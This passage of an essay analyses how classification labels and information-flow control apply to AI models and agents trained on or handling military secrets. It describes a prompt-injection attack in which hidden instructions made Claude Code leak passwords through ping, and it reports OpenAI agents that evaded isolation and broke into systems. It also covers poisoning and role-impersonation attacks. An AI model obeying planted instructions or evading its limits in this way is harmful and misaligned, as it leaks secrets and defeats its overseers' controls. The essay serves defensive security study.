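US Federal Information Processing Standard 199, which NIST issued in 2004, requires organisations to rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, according to the harm that losing each would cause. The impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic, which includes loss of life. An organisation first rates each type of information in a system. For each of the three goals, it then gives the system the highest rating that any of those types received.

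The analyst's system might come out like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informant's report | High: disclosure could get the informant killed | Moderate: a wrong time would misdirect a search | Low: analysts can wait a few hours for it |
| Saved news page | Not applicable: the page is public | Low: analysts can check it against other sources | Low: other news sites exist |
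| Drone's task list | Moderate: the enemy could keep the boat out of sight | Moderate: the drone would search the wrong place | Moderate: the drone would miss the boat |
| Whole system | High | Moderate | Moderate |

In the standard's notation, the result is

SC = {(confidentiality, high), (integrity, moderate), (availability, moderate)},

where SC stands for security category. These ratings are judgements, and they depend on what people do with the outputs. If the drone carried weapons, an altered task could kill someone, and integrity would be high.

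The standard does not apply to national security systems, which include classified military networks. Those follow Committee on National Security Systems Instruction 1253 (CNSSI 1253), which uses the same scale. For ordinary federal systems, a companion standard takes the highest of the three ratings as the rating of the whole system, so the analyst's system would be rated high. CNSSI 1253 keeps the ratings separate, which gives 27 possible combinations, and uses them to select a starting set of security controls. The analyst's unit would need strong protection against disclosure but would not have to pay for the backup equipment that a high availability rating requires.

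The US government marks information Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security. A classification level therefore rates only the harm from a loss of confidentiality, and a system's designer can't use it to judge how much harm a false or missing report would do.

Ratings also leave out likelihood. A poisoned model would have the same consequences whether an attacker needed 250 documents or 250 million to poison it, but a commander deciding whether to use the model would want to know how many were needed. The integrity of a model's weights is also hard to rate, because it matters as much as the most important decision the model's outputs will influence, and the buyer of a general-purpose model may not yet know what that decision will be.

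### What recent guidance adds for AI

Official guidance has concentrated on the integrity of data. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *AI Data Security* with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It advises organisations to record where training data came from and to use digital signatures to detect changes. It also covers maliciously altered data, risks from data suppliers, and drift, which happens when the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data.

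Signatures and checksums show that data has not changed since the signature or checksum was created. They would not have caught the 250 poisoned documents if those were already in the collection by then. The NIST taxonomy recommends publishing checksums for web-based training sets, because an attacker may buy an expired domain and replace the page. It adds that finding poisoned examples in a large collection may be very difficult.

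In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other allies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. The agencies advised against letting language models make safety decisions and asked operators to plan for the AI's failure. The guidance is mainly for operators of civilian infrastructure, such as power stations, but this advice also applies to drones.

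The US defence authorisation act signed that month required the Pentagon to develop cybersecurity and physical security requirements for companies that supply it with AI. An executive order of June 2026 established an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry partners, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. An officer who must decide whether an AI agent may propose drone tasks will find much more in these documents about handling data than about how reliable the agent must be.

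### Whether three goals are enough

Donn Parker, a security consultant at SRI International, argued in the 1990s that the triad was incomplete. He added three elements to it:

- Possession, or control, is lost when a thief takes a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN, even if the thief never opens it.
- Authenticity is lost when information does not come from its apparent source, as with a forged order.
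- Utility is lost when information is intact but useless, for example because its owner has encrypted the only copy and forgotten the key.

Defenders of the triad reply that its three properties already cover the additions. US law includes authenticity in integrity. Information that nobody can decrypt isn't available in any useful sense. The theft of the envelope is a loss of availability, because the owner no longer has the card, and a possible loss of confidentiality, because the thief might open it.

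The reply works for utility but less well for possession. Suppose a spy copies an encrypted file of model weights. The army still has its own copy and nobody can read the stolen one, so confidentiality and availability are intact for now. But the army can no longer prevent a future disclosure, since the spy can keep the file until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. A defender of the triad can count this as a risk to confidentiality, but the army still needs to know about the theft while it can protect the key and plan to replace the model.

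Authenticity can also fit under integrity, as long as engineers remember that it needs a different control. A checksum can show that a model file matches the one on a supplier's website, but an attacker who controls the website can post a malicious model with a matching checksum. A signature made with a key the attacker doesn't have would expose the substitution. The number of elements in the framework, three or six, matters less than whether the person assigning the ratings considers both altered files and files from a false source.

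Safety, in the ordinary sense of not hurting people, is harder to fit into the triad. One answer is that safety is not a property of information, because injuries and deaths are consequences of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under Standard 199, they already count towards the impact rating. This answer holds only if every harmful failure begins with the loss of one of the three.

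A machine-learning system can make a serious error without any loss of confidentiality, availability or, as the law defines it, integrity. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from images of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Suppose it mistakes a civilian truck for a missile launcher. Confidentiality is intact because nobody has disclosed anything, and availability is intact because the answer arrived on time. The legal definition of integrity concerns improper modification or destruction, and neither has occurred. The training images were genuine, the weights are exactly as the supplier delivered them, and the camera sent an accurate picture.

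The definition of integrity could include correctness. Clark and Wilson came close to this, since their verification procedures check whether data agrees with the outside world. Under that definition, misidentifying a truck is an integrity failure, but signatures, access rules and Biba's levels would not prevent it. The NIST taxonomy defines an integrity violation more narrowly, as deliberate interference, and excludes inaccuracy that no attacker caused.

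The narrower view keeps the terms clear, but someone still has to test the model where it will operate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that even varied training data may not be enough. If engineers train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, it may perform worse in the tropics without anyone noticing, because a confident wrong answer looks the same on the screen as a right one.

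An enemy can also benefit from such errors without interfering with the system. If he learns that the model does badly in deserts, he can move his launchers there. He has not touched the data, the weights or the camera, so a security team looking for a breach would find none.

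## The security level of a model trained on classified data

A model that misidentifies vehicles in deserts needs better training data, and the armed forces hold plenty of it in classified reports and images. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on such data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in an accredited data centre, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

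Until then, language models on classified networks could read secret documents but did not learn from them. A document that a model reads during one conversation need not affect anyone else's, whereas training leaves traces in weights that all the model's users share. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reported a warning that a model trained this way could reveal secrets to users who lack the clearance. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) had already described the general problem. An organisation may carefully control access to each collection of documents, but those controls can fail completely once a model fine-tuned on all the collections answers people with different access rights.

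There appears to be no public report that the planned training on classified data has begun, although the department could start without announcing it. In September 2026 Vincent described the models on GenAI.mil as tuned for government use, but that platform handles only unclassified work.

### The label of the weights

Bell-LaPadula needs no new rule to give such a model a label. Training is a program, s, that reads data sets D₁ to Dₙ and writes a file of weights, W. If the program is an untrusted subject, the *-property requires

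current(s) ≥ label(Dᵢ) for every i, and label(W) ≥ current(s).

The label of the weights must therefore dominate the label of every data set, and so must dominate their join. The join combines the highest classification level among the data sets with all of their compartments. The program that runs the model has to read the weights, so the label of every answer must also dominate the join.

As for integrity, a model that has learned from the open web is already Low under Biba's low-water-mark policy. Suppose the analyst's command takes a commercial model and trains it further on three data sets from different compartments:

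| Training data | Confidentiality label | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Open web, used for the commercial model | Unclassified | Low |
| Informants' reports from the north coast | Secret/NORTH | Medium |
| Patrol reports from the south coast | Confidential/SOUTH | Medium |
| Assessments of satellite images | Top Secret/ORBIT | High |
| **Finished model** | **Top Secret/NORTH+SOUTH+ORBIT** | **Low** |

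The analyst, who is cleared for Secret/NORTH, may not use this model, even to ask about informants' reports that she can already read. Every user needs a Top Secret clearance and admission to all three compartments, as on a network that runs at system high. If one of these users asks the model to correct the grammar of an unclassified letter, the corrected letter is Top Secret/NORTH+SOUTH+ORBIT. The supplier may not use the weights to improve its commercial product, because that would move them to a lower label.

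The High assessments do not raise the model's integrity level. Even if the command could train a model from scratch without web data, the informants' reports would keep it at Medium. Adding training data can raise a model's confidentiality label and lower its integrity level, but never the reverse.

Adding a single Top Secret page to a million unclassified ones makes a model's weights Top Secret, even if they retain nothing from that page. This may seem too strict, but the Bell-LaPadula rules provide no way to measure what the weights retain, and models sometimes repeat training passages word for word, as Cooper and colleagues found with novels.

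A possible compromise is differential privacy, a family of training methods that add random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2024), in *DOMBA*, point out that the guarantee of differential privacy suits secrets that appear in only one or a few records. In a compartment, dozens of reports may mention the same informant, and the noise needed to hide all those reports would make the model nearly useless. Jayaraman and colleagues object on principle to any guarantee that is only probable, because in their view a system either enforces access control or does not.

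### A separate model for each label

The simplest way to avoid the join is to train several models, each on data that all its users may read. A model can't repeat an informant's report that wasn't in its training data. Because Bell-LaPadula allows reading down, the Secret/NORTH model could also learn from Confidential/NORTH and Unclassified documents.

Four classification levels and c compartments give 4 × 2ᶜ possible labels, or 32 for three compartments and 4,096 for ten, although most would have no users. A more serious difficulty is that each model has less training data.

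Segal and colleagues measured this drawback. Because researchers don't have access to real classified collections, they used film reviews and recipes, treating each of 50 films and 10 kinds of dish as a separate access level. They fine-tuned a 2018 OpenAI model with 117 million weights, partly because it was old enough to have had little prior exposure to the material. They measured how well it predicted reviews and recipes held back from training, using perplexity, which is lower when prediction is better.

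A model trained on everything scored 41.6 on the film reviews and 15.6 on the recipes, while models trained on a single film or dish averaged 54.2 and 27.9. The gap might be smaller today, since current models have learned far more before fine-tuning begins. Reading down would also help models at the higher military labels, but users with low clearances would still get the models with the least training.

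### Adapters that follow the user's clearance

Training a whole model for each data set is wasteful when most of what the models learn is the same. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The common design, called LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices that hold everything learned in fine-tuning. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter adds only 65,536 numbers.

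Jayaraman and colleagues train a separate adapter on each data set. When a user asks a question, the surrounding system checks the user's identity, looks up which data sets that user may access, and loads only the matching adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues prove that each answer depends only on those adapters and the shared base model, provided that users can't tamper with their credentials.

In Bell-LaPadula's terms, an adapter is a file that carries the label of its training data, and loading it is a read. A reference monitor can enforce the read rule without examining the model's output. The analyst's system would load the north-coast adapter, and the answers she received would be labeled Secret/NORTH.

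People with access to several data sets are harder to serve. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three methods:

- *Activate* runs all the user's adapters at once and averages their effects.
- *Merge* combines the finished adapters into one beforehand.
- *Union* trains a new adapter on the combined data.

The methods were tested with an audit. The auditor asks a question from one data set twice, first posing as someone with access to that data and then as someone with access only to other data. If the system loads the right adapters, the first answer should be better.

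The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with five public data sets, one of which consisted of short factual questions divided into ten groups. When each user had access to two groups, Llama's rate of exact answers was 59 percentage points higher for authorised users than for unauthorised users under Union, but only 20 points higher under Activate and 18 under Merge. The gaps were smaller under Activate and Merge because the adapters interfered with each other and authorised users got worse answers, not because secrets leaked.

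The auditors also used membership inference attacks. A successful attack is desirable here because it shows that the auditor can tell which adapter is loaded. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores were at least 0.93 on four of the data sets when each user had access to one group. The fifth data set consisted of medical articles split artificially into similar groups, and its scores ranged from 0.77 to 1.

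These are averages over many records, so they would barely change if a clerk had put one northern informant's report into the southern training data. The proof wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because it covers only which adapters the system loads and assumes the documents were sorted correctly.

Union gave the best answers, but it may need an adapter for every combination of data sets. Three data sets have 7 combinations and ten have 1,023. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer, but they acknowledge that their approach does not support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps or scale beyond a handful of data sets. Military classification has levels and overlapping compartments, usually more than a handful of them. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise AdapterSwap and AC-LoRA, which also give each domain its own adapter, for the same limitations.

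Adapters have a practical advantage when a source turns out to be false or the command has to withdraw it, because only those trained on the source need retraining. Adapters do not help with integrity, since every adapter relies on a base model trained on data from the web.

The department also needs enough control over a model to load adapters into it. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), two of the companies with classified agreements, Nvidia and Reflection, make open models that others can build on. With a closed model, the supplier would have to provide the loading system inside the classified data centre.

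### Combining two models so that neither can reveal a secret alone

Segal and colleagues' method, DOMBA, lets a model learn general skills from all the data while suppressing secrets that appear in only part of it. The trainer divides the access levels into two groups and trains one model on each group's data. To generate each word, the system compares the two models' probabilities for every possible word and favours only words that are likely under both.

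The two models' raw probabilities are not directly comparable, because a model that is nearly certain of one word assigns very low probabilities to all the others, even if it ranks them in the same order as the other model. The system therefore divides each probability by that model's typical probability, which is the geometric mean over the whole vocabulary, and takes the smaller of the two results.

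Suppose the sentence is "The patrol boat left at", and only the first model has learned from the informant's report. Four times are plausible. In this idealised case, the first model gives every other word in the vocabulary 0.04 times the probability that the second model gives it. Dividing the first model's figures by 0.04 puts both models on the same scale:

| Next word | First model | First model, rescaled | Second model | Smaller value |
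|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true time | 97% | 2,425% | 25% | 25% |
| Each of three wrong times | 1% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The combined model leaves four possible times. An ordinary average of the two models would have given the true time a probability of 61%.

Segal and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the combined model can raise any word's rescaled probability above its value in either original model. If that probability is r₁ in the first model, r₂ in the second and r in the combination, then both r/r₁ and r/r₂ are at most √M, where M is the geometric mean, over the whole vocabulary, of the larger of r₁ and r₂ divided by the smaller. They show that no other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower limit. If the two models mostly agree, M is close to 1 and the protection is strong. In their experiments the largest ratio was 4.69, compared with 13 billion for ordinary averaging.

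A further round of training restores the information each group of users is allowed to know. For users of the northern reports, the trainer takes the model trained without those reports and fine-tunes it on them. Both models can then give the true time. Perplexity was 42.5 on film reviews and 16.9 on recipes, close to that of the unprotected model trained on everything.

To test for leaks, the researchers planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each access level's data. The unprotected model for film reviews assigned a higher probability to only about one in 270 million phrases of the same length than to the planted one. With DOMBA, the model assigned a higher probability to about 18% of them, so an attacker would have little chance of finding the planted phrase. In another test, an attacker had to tell real secrets, such as the names of a film's actors, from false ones. Some information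 still leaked, as the attack scored 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on films, where guessing would score 0.5. Against the unprotected model, the attack scored above 0.8.

DOMBA depends on the two groups of data having no secrets in common, and military data often doesn't meet that condition. A patrol boat that sails down the coast will appear in both northern and southern reports. A Top Secret assessment may repeat the main finding of a Secret one. The trainer must put access levels that share secrets into the same group, and a few widely quoted briefings could link nearly all of them, leaving no second group to compare with. DOMBA also runs two models for every answer, which roughly doubles the computation.

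### Steering the model by permission

If the command deleted all its southern reports and retrained everything, the northern analyst's answers would not change under separate models or adapters, because nothing her system loads depended on those reports. This is close to noninterference, and it holds however she words her questions. Other methods give everyone the same model, which contains or reads all the information, and try to control what it does with it. Their protection depends on the model's behaviour, which testers can only sample.

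Activation steering, the newest of these methods, changes a language model's behaviour by adding to its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the same question produces recognisably different activations depending on whose permissions the model is told to apply.

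They average these activations to get an anchor for each permission. When a question arrives, the system measures how far the question's activations are from the anchor for the user's permission. The model answers normally if they are close and refuses if they are very far away. If they are in between, the system pushes them towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the anchors for other permissions.

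Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models with seven or eight billion weights, using invented questions for five company departments. When attackers pretended to have another role, about 90% of their prompts succeeded against a model with no access rules. Writing the rules into the model's instructions cut the success rate to about 29%, and steering cut it to about 9%. Steering also made answers 10% to 25% slower.

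Sun and colleagues work with a smaller part of the activations. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation linked to permissions, so they trained a small steering correction that acts only within a limited set of directions. They tested it on medical records, using four roles, each with four levels of access. The model received the whole record and had to give only the details the user was allowed to see. With no rules, it leaked restricted details in about 97% of cases. With rules in the instructions, Llama leaked in 9% of cases and Qwen in 42%. With steering, Llama leaked in 0% and Qwen in 2.5%. When attackers added instructions, for example while pretending to be an administrator, the steered Llama leaked in 1% of cases.

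An attacker can repeat an attack that succeeds only 1% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A hundred attempts at 1% give the attacker a 63% chance, and ten attempts at 9% give about the same. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer.

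Neither group tested a model with secrets fine-tuned into its weights, which is the case the Pentagon's plan raises. Sun and colleagues say their method offers no formal guarantee and should supplement existing access control, not replace it. Under Bell-LaPadula, the steered model therefore keeps the full join as its label. It could give the analyst an answer marked Secret/NORTH only if it were a trusted subject, and a low leakage rate on a test set is not the evidence Bell required of a trusted subject.

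### Training the model to refuse

A command could also train the model itself to withhold secrets from unauthorised users. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, adds a subtle signal about the user to each question and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal shows that the user is authorised. The paper reports substantial improvements. But the signal works like a password hidden in the text, so an attacker who learned to imitate it might get the sensitive information too.

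Following access rules is also harder than refusing dangerous requests, because the right answer depends on who is asking. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark on which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several access rules interacted. The paper compares writing the rules into the model's instructions, fine-tuning the model, and deciding access in a separate step before the model answers. A separate step could provide a guarantee if it is an ordinary program that compares labels and controls what the model can read, but a second language model that judges requests can make the same kinds of mistakes as the first.

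Refusals can also reveal secrets. Suppose the analyst's colleague, who has no access to NORTH, asks whether there is an informant on the northern quay, and the model refuses to answer. He then asks about the southern quay, and it responds that it has no information. The difference suggests to him that the model has information about the northern quay. A model without the northern adapter would have had no information about either quay, so it could have given the same answer to both questions.

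The Pentagon may not welcome more refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted an AI tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The request probably concerned other refusals, such as declining to discuss weapons, but training a model to refuse less often may also weaken its refusals about clearances.

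### Fetching documents instead of training on them

Retrieval keeps secrets out of the model's weights because the model is trained only on data that all its users may see. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds relevant documents, drops those her clearance does not dominate, and gives the rest to the model. The News' *Can AI protect classified data?* reports that Brian Raymond, the head of the data company Unstructured, recommends this approach because analysts can then retrieve only what their jobs allow.

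The check on each document is the simple security property, so the system can enforce it without trusting the model. Changes also take effect at once, without retraining the model. If the analyst loses her access to NORTH at noon, her searches stop returning northern reports at noon, and if an informant's report proves false, the command deletes it.

A search index built from every document takes the join of all their labels, just as the weights would. The search program that reads it must therefore be a trusted subject, unless the command keeps a separate index for each label. Even a correct filter can leak information if it runs after the search. If the program finds the ten best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, the analyst might see only seven and infer that three secret documents match her question. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore place access control in the search engine.

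The filter should also check the access rights of everyone who will see the answer. If the analyst shares a chat with an officer admitted to SOUTH but not NORTH, the system should fetch only documents that both can read. Retrieval doesn't remove secrets that a model has already learned. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, warn that adding retrieval to a model fine-tuned on confidential data increases the risk of leaks.

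Retrieval does not let a model learn from the collection as a whole. Segal and colleagues note that it may not be enough to teach a model a new writing style or specialised vocabulary. A model trained on ten years of northern reports might have learned that one informant writes "the ferry is late" when a patrol boat stays in harbour. A model using retrieval would miss this unless the search also found a document explaining the phrase. It would also struggle to detect a gradual change across thousands of reports, since it reads only the few that the search returns.

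Segal and colleagues regard retrieval and training as complementary. The analyst might sensibly use an adapter trained on northern reports for vocabulary, and retrieval for names, times and places. Her answers would be Secret/NORTH either way. For a model that serves the whole department, retrieval is the safer starting point, because its access rules apply to documents that people have already labelled.

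### When low documents add up to a secret

Retrieval does not solve the aggregation problem and may make it worse by finding the documents that belong together. Suppose the analyst's own navy keeps three patrol boats in one harbour, and three Unclassified documents concern them. A repair contract puts one boat in dry dock for the second week of May. A dredging notice closes another boat's berth on the 14th, so that boat has to move to a port down the coast. A training schedule sends the third boat's crew away from the 13th to the 15th. An assistant that reads all three documents can tell anyone who asks that no boat will be ready to leave the harbour on the 14th.

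Every document passes the filter, and the rules give the answer the join of their labels:

join(Unclassified, Unclassified, Unclassified) = Unclassified.

An official would probably mark the answer Secret. The join is computed from the labels alone, so it doesn't reflect what the documents reveal together. Zhang and colleagues write that their steering method may handle some cases badly, including those that combine information from several permission areas.

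There are far too many sensitive combinations to label each one. A collection of 10,000 documents has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Officials instead write rules about subjects, for example that the readiness of all the boats in a harbour is Secret. A program can apply such a rule only if it can recognise the subject in an answer, which requires judging meaning as well as comparing labels.

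Another approach is to limit how many documents on a subject one person may retrieve. This slows a careless user, but a determined one can ask about the dry dock on Monday and the dredging on Thursday, or have a colleague ask about one of them. To prevent this, the system would need to record what each person had already learned. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for single questions and acknowledge that it does not track the information that accumulates over a conversation.

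The most cautious solution is to run the assistant at the classification level that the collection as a whole requires. Its answers would be Secret by default, even when every source is Unclassified, until a person approves a lower label. People without a Secret clearance could still read the contract, the notice and the schedule, but they would have to find and combine them without the assistant. The effort of doing so helped protect information for most of the history of classification.

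The *-property requires the label of a model's weights to dominate the join of its training data's labels, but it allows a higher label, and a model trained entirely on Unclassified data may need one. The Pentagon's proposed test with commercial satellite images is an example. Anyone can buy the images, but if military analysts choose and annotate them, the model may be noticeably better at recognising certain harbours. A foreign navy with access to the model could then work out which harbours the analysts watch.

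## Tracking labels through an AI agent

A retrieval filter limits which documents an agent may read, but it doesn't control what the agent does with them. The analyst's agent may read the informant's report because the analyst is cleared for it, and it may send messages to the partner's network because that is part of its job. Both permissions are correct, and the informant is in danger only if the agent puts the report into a message. An ordinary permission check can't prevent this because it evaluates each request separately. Bell-LaPadula can prevent it, but it also blocks the harmless messages.

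*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a real attack of this kind on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file, telling the agent to open a settings file that held passwords for online services and then run "ping", a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, so if the agent put the passwords into that name, the lookup sent them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that can send data out, but its designers had mistakenly exempted ping.

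The attack starts as an integrity failure, because untrusted text changes what the agent does, and ends as a loss of confidentiality. A defence therefore has to track both parts of the label (C, I), confidentiality and integrity, through everything the agent reads and writes.

### A label for the whole conversation

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through each computation and blocks flows the policy forbids. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies this method to AI agents.

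In an agent's loop, ordinary software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with either an answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. Label tracking adds three steps:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software labels it according to where the data came from.
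2. The software combines that label with the label of the conversation.
3. Before it runs the next tool call, the software checks the labels against that tool's policy.

If the conversation starts with label L₀ and the agent then reads results with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its label becomes

L = L₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

where ⊔ takes the join of the confidentiality labels and the lowest of the integrity levels. Whatever the model writes next also carries L, since the model has read the whole conversation.

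FIDES can also express confidentiality as a list of permitted readers. Combining two such labels keeps only the people on both lists. Suppose the analyst, the watch officer and a pilot may read one document, and the watch officer, the pilot and a liaison officer may read another. Only the watch officer and the pilot may read a text based on both.

Step 3 relies mainly on two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow rule allows a call to send data only to people who may read that data. If the saved news page contains an instruction to send the informant's report to a stranger, either rule would block the call. The permitted-flow rule alone would not block a call to redirect the drone based on an instruction in the page, because that call sends nothing secret to anyone.

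Trusted action alone would let the agent send out a secret when nothing untrusted is in the conversation. Costa and colleagues consider this a reasonable option because such a release can be assumed to be intentional. That assumption may hold for office email, but the analyst has no authority to release the informant's report, even intentionally, and a model can include the minute of departure by mistake, without any attacker. A classified system would therefore have to apply permitted flow to every message.

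The table follows the analyst's agent through a short conversation, using the three integrity levels from the discussion of Biba's model.

| Event | Label of the new text | Label of the conversation | Newly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks about ship movements | (Unclassified, High) | (Unclassified, High) | Nothing |
| The agent reads the saved news page | (Unclassified, Low) | (Unclassified, Low) | Changing the drone's task list |
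| The agent reads the informant's report | (Secret/NORTH, Medium) | (Secret/NORTH, Low) | Writing to the partner, fetching live web pages |

After reading two documents, the agent can do little except answer the analyst and write drafts at Secret/NORTH. Its label stays at that level even if the rest of the conversation is about the tide table. Tracking the label is still less restrictive than running the agent at Secret/NORTH throughout, because the agent could have sent the partner a summary of the news page before it opened the report.

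The ADEPT-50 system, which Weissman described in 1969, kept a high-water mark for each job, recording the highest classification of anything the job had opened. New files took their classification from the mark. Because the mark could only rise, once a job had opened a Secret file, every file it created was classified Secret or higher, whatever the file contained. An AI agent's conversation has the same problem with confidentiality, because its high-water mark can only rise, and a second problem with integrity, because its low-water mark can only fall.

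### Hiding text from the model

The main remedy is to let the agent handle a document without reading it. When a tool returns something that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If only one field of a result is untrusted, FIDES hides that field and shows the rest. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the software then replaces the name with the stored contents, which keep their original label.

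The agent calls a second language model, which has no tools, to work on hidden text. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement, called the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. The second model can follow an instruction planted in the text, but it can only produce text, which goes into another variable.

Suppose the analyst asks her agent to send the partner a summary of the news page and to copy the informant's report into her own notes:

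1. The agent fetches the page and the report. The software stores them as PAGE and REPORT.
2. The agent asks the second model to summarise PAGE. The software stores the answer as SUMMARY, with the label (Unclassified, Low).
3. The agent sends SUMMARY to the partner. The decision to send it and the choice of recipient come from the analyst's request, so they are High, and the partner may read Unclassified text.
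4. The agent adds REPORT to the analyst's Secret/NORTH notes.

The conversation is still labeled (Unclassified, High) because the first model has read neither document. If the model confuses the names and tries to send REPORT to the partner, the label on REPORT blocks the message. The agent can therefore pass on the news while also handling the report. Bell-LaPadula forbids an untrusted program running at Secret/NORTH from doing both.

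The summary may still be wrong. Costa and colleagues point out that a planted instruction could make the second model return an empty summary. Such an instruction could equally make the model return a false one. A stricter policy would require both the decision and the message to be trustworthy, but then the agent could not summarise a news page for anyone.

Variables are not enough when the next step depends on a document's contents. Suppose the analyst asks for a draft drone task only if the news page mentions a patrol boat. The first model could open PAGE, but that would lower the conversation's integrity. FIDES instead lets it query the second model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software forces the answer into that form, and the label records both the form and the source. A policy can then accept a yes or no from a Low source where it would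 reject free text, because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. The fixed form also limits how much of a secret an answer can leak.

If the answer is yes, the agent asks the second model to fill in the fields of a draft task, such as the search area and start time, and passes them on without reading them. The attacker can no longer give the agent orders, but because he wrote the page, he can still choose whether the answer is yes or no and which inlet the draft task names.

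CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside data, and a second model without tools interprets the data as the program runs (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). Each value carries a record of its source and permitted readers, and each tool has its own policy on what it accepts. These policies can be more specific than a comparison of labels, but the protection depends on someone writing every one of them correctly. FIDES lets the agent open a variable and change its plan, though doing so tightens the label. CaMeL's planning model never sees the data, so it can't revise the program if the news page refers to a second page that the analyst didn't mention.

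### What FIDES guarantees and what it trusts

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. If any fixed sequence of tool calls is run twice with only the secret data changed, everything written to public places is the same both times. The guarantee covers the data that the calls carry, but not the choice of which calls to make.

Suppose the agent opens the informant's report and then sends the partner SUMMARY only if the report says the boat has left. The message is Unclassified, so it satisfies permitted flow, but someone who knew this could learn about the boat from whether the message arrived. Noninterference would rule this out. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could call almost no tools with publicly visible effects. They also exclude timing and packet sizes, so FIDES would not stop an eavesdropper who studies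 encrypted traffic.

A more important limitation for military use is that FIDES treats the language model as trusted, along with the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. The trusted-action rule checks whether the conversation contains untrusted text, but not where the model's weights came from. If poisoned training data has given the model a backdoor, the rule allows a harmful tool call as long as the conversation contains no untrusted text. FIDES in effect endorses the model, whose weights are Low under Biba's low-water-mark policy. If every tool call inherited that level, the agent could take no important action.

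The permitted-flow rule depends less on the model, because ordinary software computes the labels without relying on it. Even a hostile model could not put REPORT into a message to the partner, although it could convey information through its choice of calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing every rule outside it.

Enforcement must then cover every route by which data can leave. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on internal evaluations with some safeguards off, misused a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to pass messages between test runs that should have been isolated, got around the limits on internet access and broke into systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. No outside attacker was directing them. A label check at each tool call would not catch data that leaves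 through a service nobody had recognized as a possible route.

### Tests on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office tasks in four simulated settings: a workspace with email and a calendar, travel booking, banking, and the chat application Slack. Each setting also has attacks that hide instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. After they removed cases they thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly, the attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent with no checks, 21 times against FIDES with its checks off, and never against either agent with the checks on.

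The figure of zero depends on two favourable choices. The researchers marked as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack uses, so no attack could come through a field labelled as trusted. They also excluded attacks that altered text without changing what the agent did or revealing anything confidential. An attack that altered a summary of ship movements would be excluded, even though it could mislead a watch officer.

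The checks also prevented a good deal of honest work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
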